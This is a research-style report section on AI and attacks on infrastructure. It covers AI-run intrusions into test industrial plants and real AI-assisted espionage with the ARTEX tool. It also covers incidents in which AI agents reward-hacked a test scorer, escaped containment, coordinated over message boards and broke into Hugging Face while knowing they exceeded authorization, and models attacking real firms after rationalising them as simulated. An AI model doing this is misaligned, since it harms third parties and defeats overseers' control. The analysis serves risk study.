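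One model took just over 16 minutes to get through the network's outer boundary and start operating in the control zone. In another test, an agent found a robotic arm, gained administrator rights, mapped the arm's protected zones and movement limits, and then moved it.

The SCADA test shows how the models coped with equipment they hadn't seen before. One model altered the wrong copy of the operators' display, detected that nothing had changed, then identified the copy the control room was using and took it over. It also found that a single gateway already had trusted connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. The model reported that an intruder could send commands to the controllers while the operators' screens showed false readings. As Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* notes, the model inferred that it could do this, and the test didn't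 show a real operator being deceived.

Some safeguards held, at least for a while. Firewalls, network separation and security software slowed the models down, blocked certain actions or raised warnings. One controller initially rejected a command to stop. In another run, a motor set to local control would not start remotely, a simple protection that doesn't depend on detecting the intruder. But the models often found another method or route. Infocom reports that they were also less visible when they used the equipment's own commands and trusted connections, which are hard to tell from an engineer's ordinary work.

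The 16-minute figure covers only one passage between two parts of the network in one run, whereas a typical successful attack on AISI's hardened network took 15 hours or more. The Booz Allen models mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, which suggests that the factory was easier to move through. This doesn't make the factory unrealistic, because real plants have default passwords too, and defenders of a plant that has them may have very little time.

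The results are strong evidence that a person working with such a model could move quickly through a plant like this one. They are weaker evidence about a model working alone, because a person had to approve every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect. This was a sensible precaution, but the reviewer could also have caught mistakes that would have set off an alarm or broken a machine.

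Booz Allen chose the environment and the objectives, and nobody has independently repeated the work. The company calls the findings preliminary and says the effects at a real site would depend on the site's layout, equipment and mechanical safeguards, and on the attacker's access. Like Frenos, Booz Allen sells protection against the danger it describes. In September it launched a product for countering autonomous AI attacks, alongside a report on the threat (Booz Allen, 2026).

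The most important difference from the Ukrainian attacks is that nobody depended on the robotic arm and no engineers tried to regain control of it afterwards.

### Whether process knowledge still holds attackers back

The title of Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) summarises the sceptics' case. Office software is much the same everywhere, so a model can learn about it from public sources and practise on copies. Each industrial plant is closer to unique. Its drawings are private, its wiring may have changed many times since they were made, and an intruder has nowhere to rehearse. A wrong command can reveal the intruder before they have achieved anything.

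Some experimental evidence supports this. Researchers at Forescout, another security company, used Claude to adapt a known attack on a programmable logic controller to a different device. Cybersecurity Dive reported that this made the attack easier, but that significant hurdles remained before anyone could repeat it without human guidance.

The counterargument is that AI already supplies part of the missing knowledge. In the Booz Allen tests, a model without engineering documents detected a protective relay from its behaviour on the network, identified it as critical to safety and worked out how to take control of it under the right conditions. Outside the laboratory, attackers with no previous interest in OT used AI to find a possible route to a Mexican water utility's controls, though Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack* reports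 that they failed to get in. The security company Kaspersky expects the gap to narrow further. It argues that industrial firms are taking their OT problems to public AI models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that builds up there. Whether that happens depends partly on what AI developers do with the material their customers type in.

Both sides are right about different kinds of knowledge. AI systems have a great deal of general knowledge, such as what a protective relay does or how to read a manufacturer's manual. Knowing which pump supplies the hospital is specific to the site. Some site-specific knowledge is in documents on the company's own servers, where an agent could read in an afternoon what might take a person weeks. The rest is known only to staff, or appears only when the plant does something unusual. However fast an agent reads, it can't shorten the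 wait to see how a plant behaves in winter. AI would probably have shortened the months of preparation in Ukraine considerably without removing them.

The knowledge an attacker needs also depends on their goal. Briefly disrupting a badly protected site may take very little. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has targeted programmable controllers in water systems, energy and government facilities. Help Net Security reports that the group's method doesn't require exploiting any software flaw. In the six months to October, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI.

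These cases weaken the sceptics' argument, because attackers got past the obstacles at some sites. They did so without any known help from AI, which also weakens the claim that AI is the deciding factor. AI probably adds little where an attack is already easy. It might add much more to a hard attack, such as causing a long outage in a large city, but no test has shown that an attacker could complete one with its help.

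AI could matter most by letting an attacker reach more places at once. In the 2015 attack, engineers could get to the substations within hours, which limited the harm more than any firewall did. Skilled people took months to find passwords and learn an unfamiliar control system for just three companies. If AI agents could do that work at fifty companies in parallel, there might not be enough engineers to restore everything by hand in a day. A blackout costing $100 billion would probably require an attack on that scale, or damage to equipment that takes months to replace. The attackers would still have to keep all fifty intrusions hidden until they struck simultaneously, and the newest models have improved least at evading detection.

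## How attackers have used AI against real targets

For deliberate attacks, the argument's third premise is that someone has both access to a capable AI system and a motive to use it against infrastructure. By late 2026, many attackers had the access or the motive. Spies and criminals had used AI to break into real organisations, and saboteurs had interfered with water, power and refrigeration equipment. But no public evidence shows that AI caused any of the sabotage.

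| Case | Suspected attacker | Physical disruption | Evidence that AI played a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | None reported | Strong: the developer could see how the group used its model |
| Mexican water utility, January 2026 | Unknown | None | Fairly good: reports name the models |
| Siemens controllers, warning of August 2026 | Not named | None reported | Five US agencies assert it but don't explain how they know |
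| ARTEX break-ins, since August 2026 | Criminals and China-aligned groups | None reported | Strong: the tool can't work without an AI model |
| US water utilities, July 2026 | Iran-linked hackers | Operators lost access to controls | None public |
| British power plant, July 2026 | Iran-linked hackers | Four days offline | None public |
| French refrigeration and hydroelectric plants, October 2026 | Iran, which denies it | Spoiled food, fires, "moderate" effects at the plants | A US minister's claim, without published evidence |

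### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In 2025, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, and got into a few of them. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an Anthropic analysis (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), reports that the victims included government and critical infrastructure organisations in several countries.

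The group connected Claude Code to common security-testing tools and let it run them. The agent scanned the targets' internet-facing services, exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected login keys inside the network and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems. It then gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records. People set the strategy and directed the last step, which was copying the data out.

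In its original report on the campaign, in November 2025, Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. This doesn't measure how much AI contributed to the result, because an intrusion involves a huge number of small actions, such as testing whether a service responds, and a handful of decisions that determine whether it succeeds. People made most of those decisions, while AI carried out most of the small actions. The estimate also doesn't show whether a skilled team could have done the same work itself, more slowly.

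Irregular notes that the model sometimes reported vulnerabilities that didn't exist or misdescribed the data it had found, so the attackers routinely checked its output. Such errors matter more in attacks on infrastructure, because a saboteur who sends a wrong command to a plant might ruin the whole operation, while a spy who chases an invented flaw loses only a little time.

GTG-1002's campaign used 30 recognised attack techniques, about as many as each of dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rates as medium risk. Guru and colleagues still gave the group the maximum risk score because it had built software that let the model chain those techniques without waiting for instructions. Anthropic could see what its own model did, which is about the best evidence anyone could have on the AI's role, but the public has only the company's summary of that evidence.

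### Attempts on industrial controls

Attackers used Claude to identify interfaces to a Mexican water utility's control systems, which they tried and failed to reach in January 2026. They had shown no previous interest in industrial equipment, so Claude may have led them to a target they would otherwise have ignored. This help was modest, but it is worrying for utilities that have relied on ordinary criminals not recognising a control system.

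Five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned on 19 August 2026 that attackers were using AI to write scripts that exploit Siemens programmable controllers, and were disguising the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools (*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*). The attackers searched for controllers that anyone could reach from the internet and that had outdated software or little or no password protection. Their main targets included the energy, water and chemical sectors.

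The attackers read from the controllers' memory and also wrote to it, which can change what a controller does. The agencies think the attackers were probably studying their targets and refining their tools so that they could disrupt operations later. The advisory doesn't name an attacker or report any disruption. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

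The agencies also write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools. They give no measurements to support this and don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts, though they may have good reasons to keep that secret. This is the closest any public case comes to combining AI with an intent to disrupt infrastructure, but outsiders can't verify the AI part.

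### ARTEX

ARTEX is a free program for penetration testing, in which security staff look for weak points in a network by attacking it with the owner's permission. A developer released it in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. Shivam describes how it works in *ARTEX explained*. An operator types in a target and an objective in ordinary language. ARTEX splits the objective into smaller tasks and gives them to several AI agents, which choose their next steps based on what they find. The operator can watch on a dashboard and intervene. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the operator connects it to one from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

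On 13 November 2026, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration testing framework. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some break-ins went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI also warned that the tool lets small groups run several campaigns at once and lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as old services and supplier portals.

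The targets include energy and telecommunications companies, but the publicly known incidents are data thefts and break-ins to office systems, not outages. In South Korea, an attacker who combined ARTEX with Claude Code stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, South Korean police also arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, and most of those attacks involved ARTEX.

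Some of the figures grew as they were repeated. In October a group that Microsoft described as China-aligned used ARTEX to attack customers of ConnectWise, which supplies cloud backup software. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customer environments. But Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) quotes an FBI statement that refers to "attempted authentication", meaning attempts to log in. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 customers that the group had compromised, about 7 per cent of the 2,250.

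Reports on another Chinese espionage group, Vapor Panda, differ even more. iAfrica reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports about 140 breaches in 11 days. Both cite the security company CrowdStrike. Only the higher figure would mean that most of the attempts succeeded.

The agents' own reports can't settle such questions. Amazon recorded ARTEX agents at work on decoy systems it runs to attract attackers, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that the company couldn't verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude reported flaws that didn't exist, so the ARTEX agents' claims deserve some suspicion.

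### The attacks that did cause disruption

In July 2026 a coordinated cyberattack hit more than 30 community water utilities in the United States. Proto Thema's *Οι χάκερ του Ιράν χτυπούν πλέον πραγματικές υποδομές*, a Greek account of Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that operators in small Midwestern towns temporarily lost access to their control panels. This was probably part of the same attack. The article lists the incident in a series that officials link to Iran.

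A small British power plant went offline for four days in the same month. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the shutdown had no noticeable effect on the country's electricity supply. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, called the plant a "small-scale energy generator". If no customer lost power, the attack caused zero person-hours of lost service, whatever it cost the owner. Nobody has published how the attackers did it.

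The most destructive case came on the night of 11 October, when attackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 French shops and turned up the temperature, spoiling food worth millions of euros. Proto Thema, citing Le Monde, reports at least 15 fires. Supermarket freezers are outside this report's scope, but the same campaign also reached small hydroelectric plants. Révolution Énergétique's *Des petites centrales hydroélectriques françaises victimes de cyberattaques attribuées à l'Iran* reports that French authorities called the effects there "moderate" and didn't say how many plants were affected.

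France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Its evidence included computers that the unit had used before and traces of Farsi, according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026). Iran rejected the accusation. On 12 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the attackers had used a Chinese AI model, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. He published no evidence, as Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* pointed out. Both had an interest in the dispute, since Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and Bessent was arguing for pressure on China over its AI models.

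Nobody has publicly shown that AI played any part in the American water attacks, the British shutdown or the French sabotage. Investigators could easily miss some kinds of help, though, because an attacker who asks a chatbot to explain a controller's manual leaves no trace of the conversation on the victim's computers.

The scale of an attack isn't good evidence for or against the use of AI. The attackers who hit seven hundred sites in one night went through internet-connected controllers that contractors use to monitor temperatures remotely. An attacker who has worked out how to misuse one such controller can repeat the method with a simple script. AI would help most in an attack where each target is different, such as the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, in which the intruders had to learn three different control systems.

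### Whether AI made the difference

Counting the attacks that used AI can overstate how many AI made possible. Suppose a gang breaks into 20 companies one year, starts using AI and breaks into 24 the next. If nothing else has changed, AI accounts for four of the break-ins, even though the gang used it in all 24. If a group of beginners who could never have broken into anything without AI manages four break-ins with it, AI accounts for all four. A count of "AI-enabled attacks" would be 24 for the gang and four for the beginners, although AI added four in each case.

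Attackers also use AI to work faster or attack more targets, which helps them even when no single break-in depends on it. ARTEX seems to offer mostly this kind of help. GTG-1002 probably benefited in the same way, since a state-sponsored group would have had skilled people anyway. The Mexican attackers are a better example of AI helping people look for things they wouldn't have known to look for, though they didn't get beyond searching.

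The best data on more ordinary attackers come from Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. In 69 per cent of cases, the user had asked Claude to help develop tools, mostly malicious software. Only 6.5 per cent had used it to move through a network after getting in. Attackers therefore use AI mainly to prepare for an attack, while most of the difficulty in shutting down a physical service comes later.

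The share of users Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the study to 56 per cent in the second, partly because more of them sought help with working inside networks they had already entered. Better detection may explain some of the rise. The study covered only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample may not represent everyone who misuses Claude, let alone people who use other models.

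The study also found only a weak correlation (0.28) between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the risk score, so differences in skill account for about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues conclude that the attackers who gain most from AI aren't necessarily the most skilled. That is plausible, but their score doesn't directly measure how much AI helped, because it doesn't compare what attackers achieved with what they would have achieved without Claude. Measuring this would take an experiment in which similar attackers try the same targets with and without AI.

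Without such experiments, officials and companies have mostly relied on judgement. In 2024 an FBI official, Cynthia Kaiser, thought AI could raise a beginner to an intermediate level, according to FedScoop's *AI fuels rise in attacks from ‘unsophisticated threat actors’* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) went further, suggesting that less sophisticated criminals could "potentially" mount large-scale attacks. But Arete, a company that investigates break-ins, concluded from an AI-assisted campaign against a common brand of firewall that AI improves efficiency at scale without replacing technical skill. These views may differ because they describe different years, since an AI agent that chooses its own next steps requires less skill from its user than a chatbot that corrects code.

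### Who can get a capable model

Developers try to keep their strongest hacking models away from attackers. Anthropic automatically blocks some requests, such as those for help developing ransomware, and requires security professionals to verify their identity before using its models for certain riskier work. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also watch for abuse and close accounts. Anthropic stopped GTG-1002 this way, but only after the group had broken into some of its targets.

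Attackers can get around these controls by using stolen accounts. Amazon's decoys recorded a campaign in which ARTEX agents searched for other people's login keys to commercial AI models. The attackers then used the stolen keys to run more searches at the victims' expense. A company can cancel a stolen key once it notices the theft, but it can't verify who is using a legitimate customer's account.

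Open-weight models are a more lasting way around them, because nobody needs an account to run one. Open Source For You's *FBI Flags Open Source AI As Emerging Cyber Threat* reported in July 2026 that, according to the FBI, such models were increasingly matching frontier systems at finding and exploiting software flaws. Open-weight models can be useful to attackers without fully matching frontier systems, and in the Frenos planning tests one of them beat half of the frontier models.

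Restricting a frontier model therefore protects utilities only until open-weight models catch up. If open-weight models lag by six months, and the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, an open-weight model would handle tasks about two fifths as long as the best restricted model could. Six months later, anyone could download a model as capable as the one restricted today.

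The FBI found that most people misusing ARTEX chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. It said this was because the models balance ability with low cost and apparently lack safeguards when the user describes an attack as penetration testing. Flash models aren't the most capable, but a cheap model that doesn't refuse seems to be good enough for stealing data from badly protected companies, so limits on the best models would have prevented few of these attacks. Those limits matter more for a difficult attack on a well-defended grid operator, where a cheap model would be more likely to fail.

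### Fear of retaliation

A government that could black out part of a rival country has to consider how the rival would retaliate. In August 2025, Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber operations, compared the situation between the United States and Iran to "mutually assured destruction". Combs (2025) reported in *Iranian cyber attack against US would be 'red line', FBI warns* that Leatherman said the United States could hit back much harder. Leatherman also thought destroying infrastructure would tend to cross a red line.

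A year later, officials suspected Iran of the attacks on American water utilities and the British power plant, and France formally accused it of sabotage. If they are right, fear of retaliation didn't stop Iran from attacking infrastructure, though it may have limited the damage. The targets were mostly small, and one security executive told Zorz that cyberattacks let a country cause harm "below the threshold of war" while remaining hard to blame. But Iran's hackers may instead have wanted to do more and lacked the ability, and the public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. The difference matters a great deal because AI could give hackers the ability they lacked without removing Iran's fear of American bombing.

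Shared tools could also weaken deterrence. When criminals and several espionage groups all use ARTEX, a victim who finds it on their network learns less about the attacker than if they had found one group's private software. Attribution is still possible, since Microsoft named a group in the ConnectWise case within weeks. But it may take longer or be less certain, and a government would want to be quite sure who was responsible before it retaliated.

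Criminals have less reason to fear a military response, but also less reason to cause a blackout. They can make money by copying a bank's customer records, which attracts less attention than cutting off a city's electricity. Check Point, a security company, found that several of the groups using ARTEX were after money. Extortion is the exception, because a utility that can't operate has a strong incentive to pay quickly. Leatherman described freelance Iranian hackers who tried to hold American hospitals to ransom in 2024, so some criminals will risk causing physical harm.

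### Whether defenders gain as much

AI also helps defenders. A manufacturer can use the same model as an intruder to find the same flaw, and it has some advantages. It has the program's original code, it can search openly for as long as it likes, and a single fix can protect every customer who installs it. If developers give their strongest models to defenders first, the defenders can search for flaws before most attackers can. The officials who spoke to FedScoop in 2024 thought AI gave defenders a clear advantage overall, though that was before AI agents could carry out long attacks.

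The usual reply is that a fix protects only the utilities that install it, and utilities are slow to do so. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw in a pump controller in January, the manufacturer releases a fix in February, and an open-weight model becomes able to find the flaw in July. A utility that installs the fix in March is protected by then. One that waits for its annual maintenance in December is exposed for five months, and perhaps for ten, because attackers can study the published fix to find the flaw.

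A plant should test each fix before installing it, and a small utility may lack the spare equipment or staff to do that, so the delay isn't always negligence. In their Siemens advisory, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn that some owners may not realise they are exposed, because an outside contractor has remote access to their controllers. In SC Media's *US warns oil and gas sectors of ‘unsophisticated’ cyberattacks* (2025), threat researcher Callie Guenther said the problem went beyond individual companies, and blamed ageing systems, weak separation between office and plant networks, and too little spending on security.

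A more basic problem with the argument for defenders is that many attackers don't need an undiscovered flaw. The people who targeted Siemens controllers exploited flaws that were already public and passwords that owners had never set or changed. Finding new flaws faster would not help those owners. Taking the controllers off the public internet would help most. This requires no AI or new software, but someone has to find every controller and give the engineers another way to connect.

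AI may well give the advantage to defenders at large companies, which can act quickly on what it finds, but to attackers when the target is a rural waterworks with two employees.

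## Attacks that nobody ordered

The argument's third premise can hold even without an attacker, if an AI system breaks into something without being told to. This happened in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had broken into three other organisations. None of the publicly known cases interrupted an essential service. Fear of retaliation may hold governments back, but it doesn't restrain an agent that is trying to pass a test, so the danger depends on how such accidents arise and what they can reach.

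### How an unordered attack arises

In most known cases, an agent had a hard goal, tools that worked on real systems, and weaker safeguards than the products customers use. The boundary between the test and the real network was also faulty, and people noticed too late.

The hard goal matters because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader checks only the result, a shortcut that passes the check gets the same reward as doing the task properly. Researchers call this reward hacking. In its technical report on the July break-in, OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and got a reward, so the training reinforced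 what it had done.

Impossible tasks make this worse, because agents can succeed at them only by cheating. The agents in July were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether they can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Nobody meant to set impossible tasks, but it is hard to tell in advance whether an attacker could use a given flaw.

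Evaluators switch off safeguards on purpose, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. In OpenAI's later experiments, the model's tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The experiments are preliminary and OpenAI's own, but they suggest that the same model is much less dangerous in ordinary use. But developers run tests without safeguards on their most capable models before anyone knows what those models can do.

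With the safeguards off, containment depends mostly on the boundary around the test. That boundary is rarely completely sealed, because agents often need some software from outside, and any service that supplies it could become a way out. A gap is easier to find with more agents and more time. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents reason, the more likely they were to join in the July activity. Thousands of agents running for days also produce far more records than people can read, which makes it harder for staff to notice that agents have found a gap.

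### The Hugging Face break-in

The trouble began two months earlier, in May, when OpenAI agents in training started leaving notes for each other on an internal server that supplied them with software. One read, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents taking a test called ExploitGym. The people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

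On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the server. Staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, which erased the messages, and let testing resume on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

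| July 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Tens of thousands started the test; some set up a new message board | |
| 10 | Found working Hugging Face login keys that were publicly exposed | |
| 11 | Entered Hugging Face's systems; about 700 took part | |
| 12 | Gained administrator-level access; many agents then stopped running | |
| 13 | Made their last significant attacks on Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
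| 16 | | Hugging Face announced a security incident |
| 17 | | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 | Took over parts of OpenAI's research systems | An alert went off at OpenAI |
| 20 | | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and began containing them |
| 21 | | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents got out of their test environment. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

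The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained internal passwords and keys, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also used a customer's account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name, and took over someone else's cloud-hosted testing application.

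Luck helped OpenAI identify its own agents as the likely attackers, nine days after they first got in. The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's network. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face login keys among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it learned that the keys had already been cancelled.

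### What the agents were trying to do

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. These include the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. When investigators say that an agent "knew" or "believed" something, they mean that it wrote so in this text or acted as if it were true.

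The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Each agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into its target. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce flags without breaking in. But they expected the scorer to check their records and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way, so hundreds of them attacked a company to find a way around that check. OpenAI was not running any such check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

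OpenAI's account and Fortune (2026) emphasise the agents' search for answers to the test more than their interest in the scorer. METR's data are consistent with both motives. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent and the solutions for about 30 per cent. An AI system made these classifications, and the investigators had little time to check them. The motive matters for prevention because removing the answers from the internet would not have stopped an agent that wanted to understand the scorer.

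On either account, the agents had no interest in harming Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own technical report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, though it kept using stolen login keys. (Some people suspect that the story was publicity, which is a question about the companies' motives rather than the agents'.)

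However, the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent called the attack malicious and did not take part. METR searched about 1,300 records and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

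The agents respected some limits, but inconsistently. One agent gained access to an email account and asked the others whether it could email a real researcher to request data. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. An agent that will use stolen keys but won't send such an email has some restraint, but nobody could safely rely on it.

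The size of the group also mattered. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, and others ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments for the group. METR thinks a single agent probably couldn't have achieved some of what the group did, even if it ran for a very long time. Testing agents one at a time may therefore understate what many can do together.

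The investigation has some unusual weaknesses. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them. They didn't notice it lying but couldn't rule that out, and they found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. The investigators also did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which is the question that matters most for infrastructure.

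### Mistaken models and disobedient ones

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into real organisations in six of them. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The earliest break-in happened in April, and Anthropic found all of them on 24 July. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had noticed the break-ins.

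Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 43 break-ins, so even a rare accident becomes likely for a company that tests on a large scale. The rate doesn't measure how often a model would attack a real target it encountered, because in most runs it may never have encountered one.

The three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

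- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four separate runs it attacked the real company, and in one or more of them it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in all four that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had written early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
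- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

A model that mistakes a real company for a simulated one needs better information. Clear instructions about which systems were part of the test might have prevented the Anthropic break-ins, as Anthropic says. Better information would have helped much less at Hugging Face, where the agents knew the limits and disregarded them. Opus 4.7 started out mistaken, but by the end it knew that its target was real and carried on. In two of the four runs, it did so by reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise.

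Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It explained away evidence that its target was real, which in a person might count as wilful blindness. But a model that spends nearly all its time in simulations will usually be right to assume it is in one. The sensible rule would be for an agent to consider the harm it could do if wrong as well as the odds. Even if it is 99.9 per cent sure that a water company is fictional, it should not tamper with the pumps unless somebody responsible has confirmed this.

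Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may behave better, since only the most recent of the three stopped by itself. AISI reported evidence against this on 4 August, when it said that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a hidden gap in the boundary can't explain these actions. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, so at most about one run in six contained one.

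In September AISI published results from a fully simulated test of GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with something the victim installs or relies on) that nobody had asked for, against targets outside its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs. These figures include only completed attacks, which depend on ability as well as willingness, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have tried just as often and failed more.

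The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

### Programs that did more than their authors intended

Software was causing unintended damage long before AI agents. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how weak network security was, and tried to make the worm harmless. It checked whether each computer already had a copy and normally moved on if so. But Morris worried that administrators would block the worm by making their computers falsely report a copy, so he made it copy itself anyway every seventh time.

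Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would check whether a computer was already infected. A computer checked 70 times would end up with about ten extra copies, each using processor time, and machines across the United States slowed down or crashed. A common estimate, which was only ever a guess, is that the worm infected 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help.

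OpenAI's internal server crashed in a similar way on 4 July 2026, when too many agents used it at once to look for ways to pass their tests. In both cases the outage was a side effect of the amount of activity. An agent that isn't trying to disrupt anything could in principle crash an old industrial controller too, because such equipment can fail when it receives unexpected traffic.

NotPetya shows how far the damage from a cyberattack can spread. In June 2017 attackers hid this destructive worm in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. The worm spread automatically through company networks and reached other countries through international firms with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk lost most of its office computers, and some of its port terminals on several continents stopped handling cargo. The United States and Britain blamed Russia's military,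 but the worm also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, which suggests that the attackers couldn't control where it went or didn't care.

NotPetya was a deliberate attack, but nobody is known to have ordered an attack on container ports in the Netherlands or the United States. That makes it the best precedent for an essential service failing because a program went beyond its purpose. However, NotPetya was designed to destroy data, which an agent searching for a test answer normally has no reason to do.

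### Whether such an accident could stop an essential service

An unordered attack could reach a utility through a shared software supplier, through controllers exposed to the internet, or through self-spreading code.

A supplier's software may run at thousands of organisations, so an agent that tampers with it could affect utilities it wasn't targeting. Mythos 5 showed how this might begin when its package ran on 15 systems it hadn't selected. But the registry's security systems soon removed the package, and its code only collected information. The package could have stopped a utility's service only if the utility had installed it within the hour on a computer its operations depend on, and the code had disabled that computer.

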